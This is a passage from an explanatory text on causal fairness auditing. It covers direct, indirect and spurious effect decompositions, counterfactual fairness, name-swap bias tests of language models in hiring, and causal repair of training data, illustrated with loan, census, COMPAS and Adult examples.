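Plečko and Bareinboim define the parts as counterfactuals. The direct effect, for example, is how much the minority's approval rate would change if the bank treated minority applicants as members of the majority while their job status stayed the same. The sums equal these counterfactuals only if the assumptions of the standard fairness model hold.

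The parts add up to the total gap however the auditor sorts the variables, so a correct sum doesn't mean the graph is right. If she mistook job status for a confounder, she would get 5 points direct, none indirect and 10.8 spurious, which also add up to 15.8.

### Estimating the sums from real records

The loan example has only four combinations of age and job status. Ten yes-or-no columns would produce 1,024 combinations, many with nobody in them. Auditors therefore estimate the sums with weights or statistical models.

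The third row of the table comes from weighting the majority applicants to match the minority's age mix. The bank approved 180 of the 400 younger majority applicants and 354 of the 600 older ones. The auditor gives each younger applicant a weight of 1.5 and each older applicant a weight of two-thirds. The result is 270 + 236 = 506 approvals per 1,000 applicants, or 50.6%.

Weighting works only if the relevant categories contain people from both groups, a condition that statisticians call *positivity*. If no majority applicant was young and without a permanent job, the auditor could not tell from the records how the bank would have treated similar minority applicants had they belonged to the majority. Very small categories are also a problem, because a few unusual people then receive large weights.

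In a lecture, Plečko and Bareinboim present *double machine learning* as an improvement on weighting alone. The auditor trains a model to predict the outcome, then uses the weighted records to correct the model's average error. *Causal Fairness Analysis of ADHD Status and High School STEM Outcomes* (2026), which applies their method to school results, describes a further precaution, cross-fitting, in which the auditor divides the records into parts and predicts the outcomes in each part with models trained on the others. This prevents a model from appearing accurate because it has memorised the records.

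### Why the order of the steps can matter

In the loan example, the auditor would split the gap into the same parts if she replaced the job rates before the approval rates. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) explains that direct and indirect effects add up in linear models, where each influence contributes a fixed amount. The order of replacement matters when one influence changes the strength of another.

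Suppose the bank also gives majority applicants with a permanent job an extra 10 points. It then approves 59% of the majority, and the gap grows to 21.4 points. The split now depends on the order in which the auditor replaces the figures:

| Order of the steps | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| direct, indirect, spurious | 8.4 | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| indirect, direct, spurious | 10.4 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
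| average of the two orders above | 9.4 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| spurious, indirect, direct | 10.6 | 8.0 | 2.8 |

The first two orders attribute 2 points of the gap to different changes. Those points appear only when both changes are in place, because 20 more people in every 100 then have a permanent job and each of them receives the extra 10 points. Each order attributes the 2 points to whichever change comes later.

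Plečko and Bareinboim respond by averaging the first two orders and call the results the *symmetric* effects. This convention is sensible, but it still involves a choice of order, because both orders put the spurious step last. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives two versions of the formula, which correspond to the first and last orders in the table.

The separate orders can be more useful than the average when the auditor has a particular remedy in mind. The gap would shrink by 8.4 points if the bank treated minority applicants as it now treats the majority, and by 10.6 points if it treated majority applicants as it now treats the minority.

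The order matters even more in the admissions records of the six largest Berkeley departments, where the admission rate for men was 14.2 points higher than for women. If each department had admitted women at its rate for men, the women's overall rate would have stayed at about 30.3%. By this calculation, the direct effect is zero and department choice accounts for the whole gap. But if each department had admitted men at its rate for women, the men's overall rate would have risen from 44.5% to 51.5%. The direct effect is then 7 points in women's favour, and the indirect effect is 21.2 points in men's favour.

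Most of the difference comes from Department A, whose admission rate was 20 points higher for women than for men. It received 31% of the men's applications but 6% of the women's, so it counts for much more when the auditor weights by where men applied. The symmetric average gives a direct effect of 3.5 points in women's favour and an indirect effect of 17.7 points in men's favour. Reporting only these averages would hide how heavily the direct effect depends on one department.

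### How opposite effects can cancel out

Opposite effects can add up to a gap of zero, as the earlier example of a university that favoured women showed. In the original loan example, the gap would also be zero if belonging to the majority directly lowered an applicant's chance of approval by 10.8 points instead of raising it by 5. The indirect and spurious parts would still favour the majority by 8 and 2.8 points, so the bank would approve 37.6% of each group.

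Plečko and Bareinboim give an example in which the direct effect is zero and the other two cancel. A company hires accountants based on a test. Women do better on it than men of the same age, but older candidates also do better, and the women are younger because many leave the profession early. The two effects are 14 points each, in opposite directions, so the company hires men and women at the same rate. Plečko and Bareinboim suggest that this might be acceptable if the women chose to move to other careers, but not if bad conditions drove them out.

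Effects can also cancel within one part. In another of their examples, a company is 20 percentage points more likely to hire a younger man than a comparable younger woman, and 20 points more likely to hire an older woman than a comparable older man. Half of all applicants are young, so the average direct effect is zero.

About 59% of the women in this example are in the younger group. The direct formula weights the effect in each age group by the share of women in that group, which gives 0.59 × 20 − 0.41 × 20 = 3.6 points in men's favour. An auditor could detect a problem from this figure but would greatly underestimate its size. To find the two opposite differences of 20 points, the auditor has to calculate the effect separately for each age group.

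Separate calculations can also support a company's defence. In a third example, a company has a direct effect of 9.2 points against women overall, but none among its most highly educated applicants. If it faced a complaint from that group, the overall figure would be misleading.

### The Fairness Cookbook

Plečko and Bareinboim combine these calculations into a procedure that they call the *Fairness Cookbook*. They also provide it as a free software package, faircause, for the statistical language R. The steps are:

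1. Obtain the data.
2. Sort the variables into the four groups of the standard fairness model. Note any hidden common causes that are known to link these groups, since they may require a different method of estimation.
3. Calculate the symmetric direct effect and its 95% confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, report evidence of disparate treatment. If it includes zero, repeat the test for people who share the same confounders, such as applicants of the same age.
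4. Calculate the symmetric indirect effect and the spurious effect, with their intervals. Leave out of the test any effect that business necessity justifies. If the interval for a remaining effect excludes zero, report evidence of disparate impact. If the indirect effect shows none overall, test it again for people who share the same confounders.

An auditor who only wants to measure the parts can report the figures and skip the tests.

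The Cookbook obtains its intervals by *bootstrapping*. The software draws a new data set of the same size at random from the records, so that some people appear several times and others not at all, and repeats the calculation. The spread of the results over many repetitions shows how much the estimate could vary by chance.

The tests are much better at finding an effect than at ruling one out. If the graph is right, a direct effect that clearly differs from zero shows that the attribute directly influences the outcome. An effect near zero may result from effects that cancel out, or from too few records. The follow-up tests reduce the risk of missing an effect, but they can also raise false alarms. An auditor who tests 20 age groups at the 95% level should expect about one apparent effect even if there are none.

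Statistical significance is also a poor guide to importance. With millions of records, the interval might exclude zero for a direct effect of a tenth of a point. The auditor should therefore report the size of each part as well as the test result.

### Salaries in the 2018 census

Plečko and Bareinboim apply the Cookbook to salaries of US government employees in 2018 census data. Men earned about $14,000 more a year than women. The confounders are age, race and nationality, and the mediators are marital and family status, education and work-related information.

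Their version of February 2023 gives a symmetric direct effect of $9,980 ± 1,049, a symmetric indirect effect of $5,126 ± 778 and a spurious effect of −$1,675 ± 955. The sign of the last figure is easy to misread. Their formula is

gap = direct − indirect − spurious

because they define the indirect and spurious effects in reverse, as a change from *x*₁ to *x*₀. In the loan example, their definitions would give −8 and −2.8 for these parts, and the gap would be 5 − (−8) − (−2.8) = 15.8. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), which applies the same split to text that language models generate, uses these reversed definitions too. The symmetric indirect effect already runs in the same direction as the gap, so the auditor adds it, but she still has to subtract the spurious effect. Even the inventors can slip here, and Plečko and Bareinboim's lecture slides print the formula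 once with a plus before the spurious effect and once with a minus.

If women are group *x*₀, as the 2023 text states, subtracting −$1,675 gives a total of $16,781, almost $2,800 more than the rounded $14,000 gap. If the $1,675 instead reduces men's lead, the total is $13,431, which is close to the gap.

The notebook *Census Dataset Analysis* supports the second reading. Plečko and Bareinboim list it as the code for this example in the 2024 edition of their work. It repeats the analysis on 20,000 records with men as *x*₀, and its parts add up to the gap exactly. The minus sign in the 2023 text probably comes from the same coding. The table shows how much each part adds to men's lead:

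| | 2023 text | Notebook |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | $9,980 | $10,891 |
| Indirect | $5,126 | $5,190 |
| Spurious | −$1,675 | −$1,027 |
| Sum of the parts | $13,431 | $15,054 |
| Observed gap | $14,000 | $15,054 |

The negative spurious part means that differences in age, race and nationality slightly favoured women, so men's salary lead would have been larger without them. An auditor who added the $1,675 would wrongly report that these differences helped men.

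In both versions, the direct effect accounts for roughly 70% of the gap. Plečko and Bareinboim call this evidence of disparate treatment, but that conclusion is too strong because "direct" covers every influence of sex that does not pass through a listed mediator. The notebook lists marital status, family size, children, education, English level, hours, weeks worked, occupation and industry, but not years of experience or seniority. If women of a given age have less experience because they took time off to care for children, the effect on their salaries counts as direct. Some of the $9,980 may well be unequal pay for the same work, but the data can't show how much.

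On the Adult data set, *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* similarly finds a gap of about 19 percentage points between men's and women's chances of having a low income, and attributes about 16 of those points to the direct effect. An auditor who finds such a large direct effect should ask which mediators are missing before alleging discrimination.

### Risk scores in Broward County

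Northpointe, now called Equivant, developed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), the software that courts in Broward County use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years were nearly twice as likely to have received a higher-risk label as white defendants who also did not reoffend.

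Plečko and Bareinboim, in *COMPAS Analysis*, applied the Cookbook to ProPublica's data. The confounders (age and sex) and the mediators (past offences and the charge) were the same as before. Their results for white and non-white defendants, with the parts in percentage points, are as follows:

| Outcome | White | Non-white | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded reoffending within two years | 39.4% | 48.0% | 1.5 ± 1.8 | 4 ± 0.8 | 3 ± 1.4 |
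| High-risk label | 34.8% | 51.7% | 5.5 ± 1.75 | 7.5 ± 1.2 | 3 ± 1.5 |
| High-risk label, among people who did not reoffend | 23.5% | 37.7% | 6.8 ± 2 | 5 ± 1.3 | 3 ± 2 |

The parts are approximate, and for the labels they fall about a point short of the gap.

The table also shows that the gap in high-risk labels is 17 points, not the 9 points mentioned earlier from Plečko and Bareinboim's 2022 preprint. The 9-point figure matches the gap in recorded reoffending, which is 8.6 points.

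Race has a clear direct effect on the labels but not on recorded reoffending, where the interval includes zero. Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that Northpointe discriminated against minorities purely on the basis of race. Here too, the missing mediators make the conclusion doubtful. The questionnaire behind the score has no question about race, so the software can't have used race itself. But some questions cover things that the data set leaves out, such as whether a defendant's friends or relatives have been arrested. If the answers differ by race, their influence on the labels counts as a direct effect of race. This may still be unfair, but a court would need to examine the questions rather than look for a hidden race variable.

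Comparing labels with reoffending has another weakness. A label turns a risk into a yes or no, which can enlarge a gap even if the predictions are accurate. If everyone in one group had a 45% risk of reoffending and everyone in another had a 55% risk, a cut-off of 50% would turn a gap of 10 percentage points into one of 100. An auditor could avoid this by comparing the underlying risk scores.

The last row of the table needs the most caution. Reoffending is a collider, since race, age and past offences may all influence it. Looking only at people who did not reoffend can therefore create links between race and unrecorded causes of reoffending. If those causes also affect the questionnaire answers, these links can distort the estimates of how much of the gap each path carries.

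Other analyses of the data set split the gap differently. *COMPAS*, another notebook for the same software, reports an indirect effect of 5.7 ± 0.5 points and a spurious effect of 4.0 ± 0.9, apparently for recorded reoffending. Its interval for the indirect effect does not overlap the earlier one, although the data are the same. The intervals cover only chance variation in the records, not differences in how analysts estimate the effects.

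In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) compared African-American defendants with all other defendants. They started with graphs from the FCI algorithm and calculated ranges instead of single figures to include non-identifiable effects. They found that race had a spurious effect on the score, whereas *COMPAS Analysis* had emphasised a direct one.

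The three-way split is also too coarse when a court accepts some mediators but not others, so the auditor then needs a fuller graph. The *COMPAS* notebook points out that confounders raise the same problem. If a judge accepts the influence of age but not of sex, the auditor has to divide the spurious effect between them.

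## Testing individual cases with counterfactuals

The direct, indirect and spurious effects in the previous section are averages over many people. They can't tell a rejected applicant whether the bank would have approved her if she had belonged to another group. They can also hide opposite effects that cancel out. Kusner and colleagues therefore judge a model person by person. They call it *counterfactually fair* if it makes the same prediction for each person as it would have made had the person's protected attribute been different. In symbols:

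P(*Ŷ*(*a*) = *y* | *x*, *a*) = P(*Ŷ*(*a′*) = *y* | *x*, *a*)

Here, *a* is the person's actual group, *a′* is another group, and *x* stands for her other recorded features. *Ŷ*(*a′*) is the model's prediction after the auditor sets the attribute to *a′* and recalculates every feature it influences. Both sides of the equation describe the same real person, with the same *x* and *a*.

### The three steps

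Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, give the example of a tax authority whose model predicts fraud from income. They assume that nationality influences income, on a scale from 0 to 1, as follows:

income = 0.5 + 0.2 × local + *u*

"Local" is 1 for locals and 0 for immigrants, and *u* stands for everything else that affects a person's income. Bob is a local with an income of 0.9. The auditor works out his income as an immigrant in three steps:

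1. **Infer the unmeasured factors** (*abduction*). Bob's *u* is 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2.
2. **Change the attribute** (*action*). Set "local" to 0.
3. **Recompute everything downstream** (*prediction*). Bob's income as an immigrant is 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.7.

She then gives the model both versions of Bob and compares the two scores. In the example, the real Bob has a fraud score of 0.2. The table shows two invented models that both give him this score:

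| Model's fraud score | Real Bob | Only nationality changed | Nationality and income changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 − income | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 − income + 0.2 × local | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The first model doesn't use nationality, but it fails the test because Bob would have had a lower income as an immigrant, which would have made him look more suspicious. The second model uses nationality and passes because its adjustment for locals cancels out the 0.2 that being a local adds to income.

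Kusner and colleagues describe an insurer that sets prices by predicting accidents. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Drivers of one race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than other drivers. If the insurer uses a linear model based on car colour alone, it overcharges drivers of that race. Adding race to the model can correct for their preference for red cars.

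An auditor who changed only Bob's nationality would pass the first model and fail the second, the opposite of the correct result. Many software tests change only the attribute in this way. As a compromise, *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) uses a causal graph to find the feature that the attribute influences most, then looks for pairs of people who differ only in the attribute and that feature but get different predictions. This improved existing test generators in 1,209 of 1,296 comparisons, though part of the gain may come from the broader definition of a failure. The method also picks the second feature's new value at random, so that value may not be the one a change in the attribute would have caused.

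Bob's records determine his *u* exactly, but a yes-or-no feature such as weekend availability would be consistent with many values of *u*. In that case, the auditor repeats the calculation for a range of likely values, which is why the definition compares probabilities.

### Summarising the tests with switch rates

To summarise the tests over a whole data set, Valério and colleagues use two rates that Carreiro and colleagues proposed in 2023:

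- The *positive switch rate* is the share of people with a negative decision who would have received a positive one with a different attribute.
- The *negative switch rate* is the share of people with a positive decision who would have received a negative one.

"Positive" only means the decision the data record as 1, which may be the harmful one. Suppose the tax authority investigates 300 of 1,000 immigrants. If all 1,000 had been locals, it would have investigated 210 of those 300 and 7 of the other 700. So the negative switch rate is 90 out of 300, or 30%, and the positive switch rate is 7 out of 700, or 1%. Reporting both rates prevents switches in opposite directions from cancelling out.

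Valério and colleagues trained several models on the COMPAS data to predict who would reoffend, without using race. One model would have changed its prediction for about 29% of the white defendants it predicted would not reoffend if they had been Black. This percentage, called the positive switch rate, is an average over several hundred possible graphs.

This figure depends heavily on the equations. Valério and colleagues assumed linear ones, so in any one graph, changing a defendant's race adds the same number of prior convictions to every white defendant's record, even if it had none. If the true effect is concentrated among fewer people, the switch rate could be quite different. The switch rate also depends on the cut-off for a positive decision. Bob's score under the first model rises from 0.2 to 0.4, which counts as a switch only if the cut-off lies between the two. An auditor should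 therefore also report how much the scores change.

### Changing the attribute along some paths only

Counterfactual fairness treats every influence of the attribute as unfair. In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa (2019) changes the attribute only along the paths that the auditor considers unfair. In the Berkeley example, a decision is fair to a female applicant if the university would have made the same decision had it treated her as a man, with her choice of department unchanged.

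Suppose the supermarket chain from the earlier sections gives applicants 3 points for each year of experience and 10 for each weekend day they can work, and deducts 4 points from members of the minority religion. Minority applicants average 4 years of experience and majority applicants 6, because other employers have turned minority applicants away. The auditor objects to the deduction and to religion's influence on experience, but accepts its influence on weekend availability.

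One minority applicant has 3 years' experience and can work one weekend day, so she scores 9 + 10 − 4 = 15. Her experience is a year below her group's average, so in the counterfactual the auditor sets it a year below the majority group's average, at 6 − 1 = 5 years. The auditor also removes the 4-point deduction but leaves her availability unchanged. Her new score is 15 + 10 = 25, so the unfair paths lowered her score by 10 points. If the auditor had changed her religion along every path, her availability might have risen to two days and her score to 35.

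The calculation needs more care when a fair path and an unfair path meet at the same variable. If experience also influenced availability, the auditor would recompute availability using the corrected 5 years of experience but the applicant's actual religion. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) describes the general procedure, in which the auditor goes through the variables in causal order, using the changed value of the attribute along the chosen paths and its actual value along all others. Choosing every path gives ordinary counterfactual fairness.

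### Why the graph is not enough

The auditor could estimate the average effects in the previous section from the graph and the data, but Bob's counterfactual income also depends on the equation. Suppose that *u* raises income for immigrants but lowers it for locals:

- immigrants: income = 0.5 + *u*
- locals: income = 0.7 − *u*

If positive and negative values of *u* are equally common, this model fits the data exactly as well as the original one. Immigrants' incomes are still spread evenly around 0.5 and locals' around 0.7, and the graph is the same. But Bob's *u* is now −0.2, so his income as an immigrant would be 0.3 instead of 0.7.

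This model is extreme, since whatever helps an immigrant earn more would make a local earn less. Milder versions are more plausible. For example, some skills might pay well only in jobs open to locals, so two locals with the same income could have very different incomes as immigrants.

Plečko and Bareinboim use a pair of models like this to criticise counterfactual fairness. They prove that when there are mediators, an auditor cannot compute the measure from observed data and the graph alone, even if the graph is complete and has no hidden common causes. She would need to know how each person would have fared in both groups, but she observes each person in only one. Kusner and colleagues accept that the equations in such models are generally impossible to test fully, even with experiments on every variable, and call them conjectures that new data may overturn.

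An auditor can still detect some wrong equations. Chiappa notes that if the equations don't match how the data arose, the inferred *u* may absorb part of the attribute's influence. If nothing in the graph causes the attribute, *u* should have the same distribution in every group. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) ran this check on Kusner and colleagues' model of law school grades. The inferred factor behind entrance test scores clearly differed between groups defined by race and sex, so the equations had not fully separated it from those attributes. But both equations for Bob would pass this check, so the auditor should report the counterfactual under each.

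Plečko and Bareinboim also object that opposite effects can cancel out even for each individual. In their example, women perform one point better than men on average, and a biased executive adds one point to men's salaries. Every employee would earn the same if they had been the other sex, so the salaries pass the test, although women are underpaid for their performance. They further object that the test misses spurious effects. If a bank rejects people from certain zip codes, and race and zip code are linked only by a common cause, then changing an applicant's race leaves the zip code and the decision unchanged.

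Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replies that the definition was mainly meant for deciding what information a new model may use, and that the salary example contains no prediction. He adds that analysts who accept some influences of the attribute can use a path-specific version. This is a good defence of the original definition, but auditors often have to judge existing decisions. In a case like the salary example, an auditor should test the direct path separately.

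### Is it just demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter argue that counterfactual fairness is "basically" the same as demographic parity. If they are right, auditors could skip the equations and compare how often each group receives a positive decision.

They prove that a counterfactually fair model satisfies demographic parity, provided that the unmeasured factors are independent of the attribute. If changing people's group changes none of their predictions, and the groups are otherwise alike, the predictions must have the same distribution in each group. They also claim that anyone can turn a model that satisfies parity into a counterfactually fair one by treating the model's own prediction as the unmeasured factor. By definition, changing the attribute does not change this factor, so the prediction stays the same too.

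On the law school data, an unconstrained model had an average error of 0.881. A simple adjustment that rescales each group's results to the overall average and spread had an error of 0.919, and a causal method that infers each student's underlying knowledge had an error of 0.936. Both methods came close to parity between groups. Another causal method had a lower error, 0.908, but its predictions differed between groups.

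Silva, a co-author of the original definition, rejects the equivalence in both directions. The first direction holds only when there are no confounders and every path counts as unfair. Consider the bank from the previous section, where 40% of the minority applicants and 60% of the majority were over 40. If it lent to everyone over 40 and nobody else, it would be counterfactually fair with respect to ethnicity, since changing an applicant's ethnicity does not change their age. But it would approve 40% of the minority applicants and 60% of the majority.

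Silva objects to the second direction because calling a prediction an unmeasured factor does not make it a real cause of anything. The second model in the table for Bob illustrates this point. It effectively scores people by comparing their income with their own group's average, so it satisfies demographic parity. With the original equation, Bob's score is 0.2 whether or not he is an immigrant. With the alternative equation, his income as an immigrant would be 0.3, and his score would rise to 0.6.

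Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that they choose a causal model to suit the prediction. Their result therefore shows that the predictions are fair in some causal model, but an auditor needs to know whether they are fair in the model she can defend. In that sense, Silva is right that equal rates don't establish counterfactual fairness.

The first direction is still useful in an audit. If there are no confounders and the auditor objects to every path, a gap in the model's predictions is enough to show that the model is not counterfactually fair, whatever the equations are. Bhadane and colleagues prove this for the Berkeley example, but they point out that the university would then fail the test because of its overall gap, even if every department treated men and women alike. An auditor who accepts the path through department choice should use the path-specific version.

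### Swapping names in applications to language models

Auditors of language models often use a simpler test that needs neither a graph nor equations. They take an application, change only the name or the pronouns, and see whether the model's answer changes.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran such a test on 14 language models. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each, making 24,024 pairs. The two candidates in a pair had the same age, sex, education and work history, but one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white one. Each model received one profile at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to inviting the candidate to a phone interview.

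GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, invited only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. It favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points in a large field experiment with human employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, though two of those results aren't significant after correcting for the number of tests. In a similar test for sex, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

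As with switch rates, the gap alone leaves out much of what happened. Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the 3.01-point gap, gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%, but about four-fifths of these differences cancelled out because they went in opposite directions. Some of the differences may only reflect the model reacting to any change of name, which an auditor could check by swapping two names from the same group.

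Results also vary between tests. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five newer models. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. When ranking four candidates, the models placed the first one listed 0.11 positions higher on average, an effect at least comparable to any demographic difference in the rankings. When the applications differed only in the names, the models ranked them equally every time and described the request as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, so the researchers disguised their main ranking test by mixing applications of different quality.

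The result also depends on which signal of group membership is changed. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites Tonneau and colleagues' study of 14.8 million prompts, in which different signals of the same group had only partly overlapping effects on the models' answers. Names can also suggest social class, so a name swap can't separate the effect of class from that of race.

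The main limitation of a name swap is that it changes only the perceived attribute. The candidate keeps the same schools and jobs, just as Bob kept his income of 0.9 when the auditor changed his nationality. A language model that rejected everyone with less than five years' experience would pass the test, even if discrimination by earlier employers had left most minority applicants below that limit. A name swap is enough if the auditor objects only to the direct influence of perceived race. To test the influence through work history as well, she also has to change the work history, which requires equations for how it would have differed.

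## Repairing the training data

Once the auditor knows which paths are unfair and how much of the gap they account for, she can change the training data so that a model no longer learns from them. She can edit the graph and simulate new records, train a generator that leaves out certain arrows, repair the existing table, or map one group's values onto the other's. Each method produces a table that any learning algorithm can use. But the model will score real applicants using unrepaired data, and it may treat them less fairly than the repaired table suggests.

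### Deleting a column and deleting an arrow

In the loan example, the majority leads by 15.8 percentage points: 5 come directly from ethnicity, 8 through permanent jobs and 2.8 through age. Suppose the bank trains a model on its records to predict an applicant's chance of approval.

If the auditor removes the arrow from ethnicity to approval and simulates the approvals again, applicants of the same age and job status have the same chance of approval regardless of ethnicity. The gap falls from 15.8 to 10.8 points.

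Deleting the ethnicity column, by contrast, leaves the approvals unchanged. The model then uses only age and job status, and 62% of the people with permanent jobs belong to the majority. It therefore attributes part of the majority's 5-point advantage to having a permanent job and another part to being over 40. Its predictions for the two groups differ by 11.2 points.

The extra is only 0.4 points because age and job status reveal little about ethnicity. If the records also included neighbourhood, and almost everyone in each neighbourhood belonged to the same ethnic group, the model could recover nearly all 5 points. Removing the arrow prevents this, because neighbourhood then no longer helps to predict approval among people of the same age and job status.

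Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Capuchin*, describe an experimental recruiting system that Amazon trained on ten years of its own data. The system favoured men. Amazon edited it to ignore gender but had no guarantee that it would not discriminate in other ways, and abandoned the project in 2017.

### Editing the graph by hand

Ghai and Mueller (2022), in *D-BIAS*, present a tool that lets a person delete or weaken arrows on a screen. It works as follows:

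1. The software draws a first graph with the PC algorithm and fits a linear equation to each variable.
2. The user corrects the graph. After each correction, the software shows whether the graph fits the data better or worse.
3. The user deletes or weakens the arrows that she considers unfair.
4. The software simulates new values for the variable at the tip of each changed arrow and for everything downstream of it. It copies all other columns unchanged.
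5. It rescales the simulated columns so that their overall averages or proportions stay close to the original ones.

To delete the arrow from ethnicity to approval, the software would replace the applicant's ethnicity in the equation for approval with a random value. To weaken the arrow by 35%, it would give the real value 65% of its original weight and the random value the other 35%.

Ghai and Mueller tried the tool on 3,000 records from Adult, in which 31% of men and 12% of women earned more than $50,000. They deleted the arrows from gender to marital status, type of employer and working hours, but kept the one from working hours to income. In the simulated table, the gap fell from 19 points to 6, and the share of women with high incomes rose to 21%. A model trained on this table predicted people's original incomes with 75% accuracy, compared with 82% for a model trained on the original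 table without the gender column.

On the COMPAS data, the difference in false positive rates between racial groups fell from 17 points to under 2, but the gap in the outcome fell only from 12.1 to 11.1 points. Ghai and Mueller suggest that unrecorded proxies or overly simple equations may explain why the tool can't always close a gap.

The simulated outcomes also vary less among similar people than real ones do, because the equations leave out unmeasured factors that affect real outcomes. In the original COMPAS data, about 34% of a person's closest matches had a different outcome, compared with only 2% in the simulated data. Ghai and Mueller count this drop as a gain in fairness, but much of it probably comes from losing real variation.

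They also ran a user study with ten people, eight of them graduate students. Each participant used both D-BIAS and a mock tool that repaired the data automatically. All ten completed their five tasks in D-BIAS. They rated it higher than the mock tool for trust, accountability and interpretability, but found it harder to use and more mentally demanding. The study can't show which approach repairs data better, because the researchers gave the mock tool the same results as D-BIAS at its best. It also didn't test whether people with different views would delete the same arrows.

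The user decides what counts as a repair and can make the bias worse. When Ghai and Mueller doubled the strength of two arrows on the path from gender through marital status to income, the share of women with high incomes fell to 1% and the share of men rose to 38%. They recommend choosing users carefully and checking the tool's log of changes.

### Why a fair table can produce an unfair model

The 6-point gap on Adult applies to the simulated table. A model trained on that table may produce a larger gap among real people, whose marital status and working hours still differ by gender. The loan example shows how much the two gaps can differ. In the table below, the model uses age and job status, and its gap is the difference between the groups' average predicted chances of approval.

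| What the auditor does | Gap in the training table | Gap in predictions for real applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the ethnicity column | 15.8 | 11.2 |
| Shuffles the ethnicity column at random | about 0 | 11.2 |
| Removes ethnicity → approval | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Removes ethnicity → approval and ethnicity → job | 2.8 | 10.8 |
| Removes ethnicity → approval and job → approval | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Shuffling the ethnicity column makes the table look perfectly fair, since ethnicity is now unrelated to every other column. *Beyond Privacy* (2023) uses a similar example, in which someone publishes a copy of real data with the protected attribute assigned at random. Anyone who trains a model on this copy will find no gap between groups, deploy the model with confidence, and discriminate against real people.

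The fourth row shows a more tempting mistake. The auditor objects to the path through jobs, so she simulates a table in which both groups have permanent jobs equally often at each age. Only the 2.8 points from age remain in that table. But the model still learns that a permanent job raises the chance of approval by 40 points, and real minority applicants are still less likely to have permanent jobs.

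She could fix this by adjusting each new applicant's job status before giving it to the model. The bank would then have to use ethnicity in every decision, which may be illegal. Or she could remove the arrow from job status to approval, as in the last row, so that the model learns not to use job status. The bank wouldn't need to know anyone's ethnicity, but the model would lose a useful predictor.

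### Generating synthetic data without certain arrows

*DECAF* (van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues, 2021) builds this second solution into a generator of synthetic data. The user supplies a table and a causal graph, and the graph may come from a causal discovery algorithm. DECAF then trains a small neural network for each variable to generate that variable from its direct causes and random noise. It also trains another network to tell synthetic records from real ones, and the generators improve until that network often gets them wrong.

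DECAF produces new records in causal order, starting with the variables that have no causes. To remove an arrow, it gives the network at the arrow's tip a substitute for the cause's value, such as one drawn at random from the population. The user can therefore make several versions of the data without retraining the networks.

Which arrows to remove depends on what the user wants from a model that will score real people:

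- To stop the attribute from influencing predictions directly, DECAF removes the arrow from the attribute to the outcome. If both of them influence some third variable, it also removes one of the arrows into that variable.
- To reach demographic parity, it also cuts every other link between the outcome and a variable that is related to the attribute and would help a model to predict the outcome.
- To allow differences that certain accepted variables explain, it cuts only the links to variables that are still related to the attribute among people with the same accepted values.

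In the loan example, an auditor who accepts age as a factor in approval would remove the arrows from ethnicity and job status to approval, as in the last row of the table above. To achieve demographic parity, she would also have to remove the arrow from age. A model trained on the repaired data would then give everyone the same chance of approval, because nothing left in the data would predict it.

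Van Breugel and colleagues tested DECAF on the Adult dataset, with gender as the protected attribute. They trained a model on each synthetic table and evaluated that model for use on the original population. The ranking score is the chance that the model ranks a random high earner above a random low earner, so random guessing scores 0.5. The other columns are in percentage points, and all figures are averages over ten runs.

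| Training data | Ranking score | Change in prediction if only gender changes | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.807 | 11.6 | 18.0 |
| Synthetic, no arrows removed | 0.781 | 15.2 | 19.8 |
| Synthetic, no direct influence | 0.765 | 0.4 | 5.4 |
| Synthetic, accepted variables allowed | 0.769 | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| Synthetic, demographic parity | 0.672 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Most of the gap disappeared with little loss of performance. Removing the last few points reduced performance much more, because the model could no longer use any variable related to gender. Van Breugel and colleagues point out that a user who cared only about performance would choose the more biased tables, so an organisation that wants others to train fair models should publish only a repaired version.

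DECAF's guarantee assumes that the graph represents the relevant independences correctly and that the user trains the best possible model on plenty of data. The main method also assumes no hidden common causes. Generating data can add bias of its own. Even with no arrows removed, the synthetic version of Adult had a slightly larger gap than the original. *Downstream Fairness Caveats with Synthetic Healthcare Data* (2022) found a clearer case in heart disease records. Models trained on the real data identified positive cases about equally well among men and women, while models trained on synthetic data did so less evenly.

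*Synthetic Data* (2022) treats making one fair data set for every use as an open problem, because a model's fairness depends on the people it is used on. Fairness also depends on the outcome being predicted, so a table that DECAF has repaired for predicting income could still be unfair if someone used it to predict occupation.

### Repairing a table without drawing a graph

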